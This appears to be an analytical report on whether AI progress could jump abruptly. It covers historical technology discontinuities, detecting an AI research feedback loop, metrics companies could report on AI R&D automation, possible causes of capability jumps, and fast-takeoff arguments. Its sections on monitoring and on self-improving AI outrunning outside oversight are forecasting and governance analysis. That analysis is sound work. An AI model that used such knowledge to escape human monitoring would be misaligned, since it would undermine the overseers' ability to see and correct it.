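To find out how often technologies jump, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples from readers, friends and a public bounty, and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. It found usable data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts 88 discontinuities of at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only ten events caused a robust discontinuity of a century or more, and the table lists six of them.

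| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
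| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked for what the jumps had in common. Measures of one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any size, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Trends that had followed a consistent straight line or exponential curve were about half as likely to jump as those that had switched between the two. Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A forecaster should therefore not assume that AI progress would return to its old pace after a jump.

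Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which is what the fastest ocean liners averaged around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record for crossing the Atlantic all at once. Grace thinks that people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from missiles too, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

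The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warship sizes fit a curve that heads toward infinity in the late 1860s, like the growth equation with *r* above 1, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along that curve, and by Grace's account it took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.

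The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier progress. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

These counts imply different probabilities of a jump in AI, depending on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts found about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of data, which implies a 0.3% chance over three years for any one measure. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities, which implies a 13% chance of at least one if AI sets ten records in those three years. The per-year estimate includes long periods in which little happened, and the per-data-point estimate treats a new AI model as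 being as likely to be a discontinuity as a record-breaking bridge.

AI Impacts describes its counts as a loose upper bound, because it went looking for jumps. The counts also don't cover leaps of a year or two, which are much smaller than the jumps it included. The study is good evidence that large jumps happen but are rare. However, it doesn't give forecasters a number they can put straight into a model.

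### How soon an acceleration would be visible

If AI research enters a feedback loop, progress will accelerate, and governments will want to know as early as possible. Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could detect this in their model, where ideas arrive at random. To make detection as easy as they could, they assumed the observer sees every idea arrive, knows the starting rate, and knows how much each idea would raise that rate if there were a feedback loop. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

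The table uses the same settings as the 17-month example. The last column gives the time left before software quality would become infinite in the model.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decide | Average time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
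| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days (2 to 19) |

Small ideas give much more warning. When ideas are small, the number needed is about

3.2 / *ℓ*^(2/3)

where *ℓ* is the proportional rise in the rate of new ideas that each idea causes. Ideas with an eighth of the effect require four times as many observations, but they arrive eight times as often, so the observer can decide in about half the time. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer is sure only when software is already improving about ten times as fast as at the start.

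Real observers would have a harder time. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that observers who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. With 1% ideas, that would leave them about seven and a half months instead of ten. Outsiders also see finished models, which each combine many ideas, and they don't know when an acceleration began. They would probably check repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. If the feedback could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

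But the model's observer looks only at when ideas arrive. A real observer could also look at who is doing the research and how a company uses its chips.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of the extent of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. The table lists those most relevant to spotting an acceleration.

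| Measure | Possible sign of acceleration | Other explanations or problems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster each year | Larger training runs can also raise efficiency |
| Compute for running AI inside the company | It grows faster than compute for customers | Customer demand may have changed |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | Chips may cost more, or training runs may be larger |
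| Researchers' time | They spend more of it directing and checking AI | The company may have changed its priorities |
| Number of researchers | It falls | The company may have less money or a new strategy |
| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt its recommendations with little change | Staff may understate its role |
| Actions AI may take without approval | They come to include starting large training runs | Written rules may not match practice |

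Only the first row measures progress directly. The others mostly show automation that has already happened, so they may give little warning. Benchmarks of research skill could give more warning, but it is hard to use them to predict what companies will automate. The number of researchers could even be misleading, because people may become more valuable just before full automation, when progress depends on the few tasks that AI can't do.

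The last of those tasks, setting the direction of research, is the hardest case. If AI did everything else, progress might still be slow, although most of the measures would show very high automation. Automating this task could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the measures, so companies would need to watch particular tasks as well as totals.

Most of these figures exist only inside companies, which may consider them commercially sensitive or understate automation to avoid regulation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues also say governments should consider requiring standard reports. These would include how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers. Researchers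 need this breakdown to estimate *r*.

One signal outsiders can watch, Todd suggests, is the price of renting AI chips, which should rise as AI workers become more valuable. The price had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A boom in ordinary coding tools could also have caused that rise.

Companies would still have to decide how to respond to a worrying figure. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures like these, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but that pace is much harder to measure than the number of hours agents run.

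## What could cause a jump

A test for discontinuities can only confirm a jump after it happens. To get any warning, a forecaster has to know what could cause a jump and which signs would appear first.

Most of the proposed causes would act like a sudden multiplication of effective compute, which makes them easy to compare. At Kwa's growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, so an advance that multiplies it by *g* brings

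12 × log(*g*) / log(13)

months of progress at once. A factor of 5 is worth seven and a half months, a factor of 10 is worth 11 months, and a factor of 1,000 is worth two years and eight months. Ten years of progress, the least that AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity, would take a factor of about 140 billion.

### A much better method

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the best candidate for a leap in method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured its advantage over the LSTM, the network design it replaced, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models of both kinds at several sizes and compared how much compute each kind needed to predict text equally well.

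| Point of comparison | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An easy accuracy target | 7.9x | Experiments with small models |
| A harder accuracy target | 29x | Experiments with small models |
| Training budgets of 2017 | About 77x | Extrapolation |
| Training budgets of 2023 | 352x | Extrapolation, for an early version of the transformer |

The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. In 2017 it was a factor of 77. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year in that period and that algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year. At those rates, a factor of 77 is 21 months of progress. Because the transformer accounted for much of the efficiency growth, it may be fairer to compare it with growth in compute alone, which gives about three years. Either way, the advance was big but far short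 of ten years of progress.

Even that gain, which came from a single invention, grew over many years as companies bought more chips. Someone who measured efficiency against an LSTM would have seen steady progress after 2017 even if nobody had invented anything else. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs get larger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

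Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured in logarithms, to the switch to transformers. Most of the other changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5 each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress comes in rarer and larger steps than a smooth curve suggests. However, they extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage.

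Reasoning models brought a smaller leap. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, or about 11 months of progress at Kwa's rates, although reasoning models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

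The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reasoning therefore brought both a jump and a steeper trend, but possibly only in some kinds of work.

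The steps after that were small. Between March 2025 and March 2026, eight models in a row set new records on the ECI, each scoring 0.3 to 2.8 points above the last, according to Epoch AI. At a rate of 14 points a year, the largest step was about ten weeks of progress.

Forecasters should test new methods at several sizes to try to spot an advance like the transformer early. A method whose advantage grows with size deserves more attention than one with a larger but constant advantage. Such testing is expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. A company could then discover a jump only after paying for a big training run.

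More compute also makes such methods easier to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With that year's compute, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers would be very unlikely to miss an improvement that large.

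### Unused capacity in models and chips

A trained model can often do more than its users have learned to get out of it, so a technique that takes little compute can suddenly improve its performance without a new training run.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such techniques and compared them by estimating how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without each one. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken more than 20 times as much compute to train.

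| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Writing 100 answers and picking the one a second model rates highest | Over 26x on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200x |
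| Training on cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers | Over 2,000x on two mathematics tests | About 10% | Over 64x |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. At Kwa's rates, a factor of 5 equals seven and a half months of progress, and a factor of 20 equals 14 months.

These gains are usually narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other people's experiments and did not know how large the gains would be if the techniques were combined, or how the gains would change in larger models.

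Competition also leads companies to use up spare capacity quickly. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use were add-ons in 2023, but companies now train their models to do both from the start. The remaining capacity lies in methods nobody has thought of yet. The best way to look for it is to test a model with many attempts, good tools and a large budget, and compare the result with ordinary use. A wide gap means the model has abilities most users don't see. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping a safety buffer by starting protective measures before tests show that a model is dangerous.

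Chips can have unused capacity too. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models, its arrival could increase a leading company's research labor about a thousandfold without any new chips, based on Chan and colleagues' estimate.

The company's research output would rise by much less, because the same chips also have to run the experiments. The jump is also less sudden than it sounds, because companies are already filling their chips with less capable agents.

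### The last human task

Automating the last human task removes the limit that people place on the speed of research, so a leap looks inevitable. But other things also take time. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 2% of the time research used to take, and that nobody can shorten this. If *h* is the share of the work that only people can do, and AI does its own share almost instantly, research runs

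1 / (*h* + 0.02)

times as fast as before.

| Share only people can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8x |
| 5% | 14x |
| 2.5% | 22x |
| 1.25% | 31x |
| 0.6% | 38x |
| 0.3% | 43x |
| None | 50x |

If one advance automates all of the last 10%, research becomes six times faster at once. If the tasks are automated one at a time, each step in the table less than doubles the speed, and automating the final task adds only about 16%, because by then people do so little of the work that they barely slow it down.

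AI could still automate the tasks in quick succession, even if they differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose each halving of the human share takes a year of research at the original speed. At eight times that speed, the first halving takes six weeks. The next takes less than four weeks, and all five halvings in the table take three and a half months. Outsiders who checked twice a year would see research go from eight times its old speed to 43 times, though insiders would see a series of separate advances.

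Tasks could also be automated together if they all depend on one ability that models lack. Research taste could be that ability, since researchers need it to choose experiments, notice which results matter and set a project's direction. In Anthropic's tests, models often improved on researchers' bad decisions but rarely on their good ones. If weak taste is what keeps people in charge of many different tasks, fixing it could automate most of them at once.

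No company has fully automated its AI research, so there is no example to learn from. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of the whole economy offers one guess at how quickly AI could advance. Astral Codex Ten reports that in this model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden drops from one millimeter to the next but is still too steep to ski down.

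A jump is more likely if AI's scores on the tasks that people still do are close and rise together. If the scores are far apart, AI will probably automate the tasks one by one. The overall level of automation wouldn't give this warning, because it could be 90% in both cases.

### A sudden increase in compute

A company could also leap ahead by training a model with far more compute than the trend predicts. It usually can't do this in secret, because a new data center takes years to build and needs a lot of electricity.

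A company could act faster by moving chips it already has. By one estimate, OpenAI's final training runs used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024. A company with that split could make one run up to ten times larger by stopping almost everything else, including the experiments that lead to later models. It would gain roughly 11 months of progress. A slow period should follow, because the company couldn't do better until its ordinary growth caught up.

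Claude Mythos Preview may be a recent case, as Todd suggested. But a rough outside guess of its training compute, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, is close to the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic could still have exceeded its own trend, but it hasn't published a figure that would show whether it did.

More compute could have a larger effect if it makes new methods work. Forethought describes a view in which each scale of training has its own set of useful algorithms, so larger runs make new ones useful. On this view, past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Holding compute fixed would slow progress more than the usual estimates imply, because many past gains needed larger runs. But researchers who reached a much larger scale could find a stock of methods that had never been worth looking for.

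A policy meant to make AI progress gradual could leave the conditions for a jump in place. Forethought discusses one proposal, *AI 2040*, which would let the largest training runs grow a millionfold by 2035, from about 10^26 operations to 10^32, while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought doubts that people could avoid finding better algorithms at that scale. If automated researchers then began working on algorithms, they might have much more to discover than they would today.

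### Progress that outsiders can't see

Companies use new systems internally before they release them, so the public sees several internal steps as one. Suppose a company's models improve by 28 points a year on the ECI, twice the recent trend, in steps of about 2 points. If it releases a model every two months, the public sees gains of about 5 points. If it switches to one release a year while improving at the same pace internally, the next model is 28 points better than the last, which is two years of progress at the recent trend.

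Mythos Preview again shows how this can mislead people. Mowshowitz pointed out that it looked like a single jump among Anthropic's public models, but more like part of an acceleration once METR added unreleased ones.

Delays in public disclosure have so far lasted weeks or months. METR (2026) wrote down its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, almost seven weeks later. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to fully automate AI research. The public also waited from July 15 to November 5 to learn that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. If progress was running at 28 points a year, models advanced about 4 points during the first delay and 9 during the second.

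Evidence from inside an AI company doesn't always show a jump. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, and the small amount of extra evidence Anthropic shared supported that judgment.

AI companies can also get more out of a model than the public gets from the same model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That figure is loose, but even a far smaller difference would matter, because extra attempts and longer reasoning can add a lot to what a model can do.

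Competition for customers limits how long a company can hold a model back. That pressure weakens if the model is worth more for doing research than as a product, or if a government asks the company to wait. Ord adds that self-improvement could make the gain from each release larger, so society would have no chance to learn from the problems of the models in between. Outsiders would get the most warning from reports on internal models and on how much compute each company uses to run them, since public test scores would come too late.

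### The older argument for a sudden takeoff

The idea that AI could leap from unimpressive to overwhelming is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, set out a version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed another in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or months, using very little compute, while the rest of the world looks much as it did before.

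Bostrom summed up what determines the speed in an informal equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is fast if optimization power grows quickly or recalcitrance is low. Yudkowsky emphasized optimization power. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky thought human brains, and even more so human institutions, were so inefficient that AI would be far better than people at AI research.

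Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a superintelligent AI first. That version would already be useful enough to transform the economy and military power before its successor arrived. Improvement would be continuous and would involve a whole industry instead of one small team.

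According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. He gave about a one-in-three chance that takeoff would be fast instead.

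Supporters of a sudden takeoff often point to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and diverged recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build rockets. This suggests that a small change in design can have enormous effects. Critics often reply that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities and would pick up the early gains that evolution did not favor.

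### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Byrnes accepts that language models have improved gradually, but he still expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and he expects somebody to find a different design that works more like the human brain. The brain shows that such a design exists, and its blueprint has to be fairly simple, since it fits in the human genome. People learned to farm, do science and run companies with that one design, without anyone redesigning it for each job.

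His estimates differ greatly from those of other forecasters. He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card. Once the design did anything impressive, it would need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, compared with millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. That transition would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run. He estimated, with little confidence, that such AI was 5 to 25 years away.

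Byrnes expects the recalcitrance term in Bostrom's equation to be low, so takeoff would be fast even if nobody put more effort into AI research. Self-improving AI would only shorten the end of an already short takeoff.

Byrnes also has an answer to Christiano. Language models became useful early because they gained a great deal of human knowledge by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more. The slightly worse version of a brain-like system would exist, but nobody would have a use for it, because language models would do everything better until shortly before the end of its development.

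Critics reply that the first brain-like systems would probably work badly, and that developers could combine them with language models, which would blend the new method into the existing trend. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle took a long time to remove, and if that obstacle let the system do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence. He can't think of such an obstacle, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because engineers often discover obstacles only when they try to build something. The figure for compute also depends on his view of what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

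Another objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable design. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

Language models might also find the new design themselves, which would make the discovery part of the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes doubts this because he expects them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. That prediction now looks wrong, since AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and do some of the research with only high-level supervision, as Chan and colleagues report. If language models can help find a brain-like design, it could come sooner than he expected, and it would arrive in a world that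 AI had already changed a great deal.

### What the record of 2025 and 2026 can settle

The older argument is a chain of separate premises, and recent events bear on some of them much more than on others.

| Premise | Who relied on it | Record of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps with AI research will speed up AI progress | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Supported. METR thinks AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic |
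| Weaker versions come first and are already useful | Christiano | Supported for language models, which wrote most of Anthropic's code well before they could do research alone |
| Capability rises in small steps | Christiano | Mostly supported by public test scores, though the steps now come faster |
| A small team with little compute can get there first | Yudkowsky, Byrnes | Contradicted for language models. Untested for other designs |
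| The economy changes dramatically before superintelligence arrives | Christiano | Not yet supported |
| Improvement gets easier, or stays easy, near and above human level | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Byrnes | Untested for AI research as a whole |
| A very different design could make current methods obsolete | Byrnes | Untested |

The premise about small teams has held up worst. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. The mechanism Yudkowsky described has held up better, since AI is speeding up AI research, but this is happening inside some of the most closely watched companies in the world.

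Christiano has been right about the path of language models so far, but his economic prediction is at risk if the shortest timelines are correct. A four-year doubling of world output that started today would end in late 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows development. If that led quickly to growth fast enough to double output in a year, Christiano's prediction would fail, even if each model had been only slightly better than the last. Even when capabilities improve in small steps, there may be little warning in the economy, because companies and governments take years to change how they work.

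Byrnes's main premise is the hardest to test, because we can learn a lot from a smooth ECI trend about the methods that produced it but almost nothing about a method nobody has invented. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that "new paradigm" can mean many things. Its landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017 and reasoning in 2024, and each kept most of what came before. A new design that also used neural networks and deep learning could run on the same chips and draw on the same expertise, so companies could adopt it quickly. It would also be more likely to appear first as a modest improvement to existing models.

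A design that shared almost nothing with language models would give much less warning. Byrnes expects the early work to consist of obscure papers about toy systems that only do things language models can already do. Forecasters could search these papers for systems that learn from unusually little data and improve unusually fast as they grow, but most of the papers will lead nowhere. The usual capability trends wouldn't change until the design was nearly finished.
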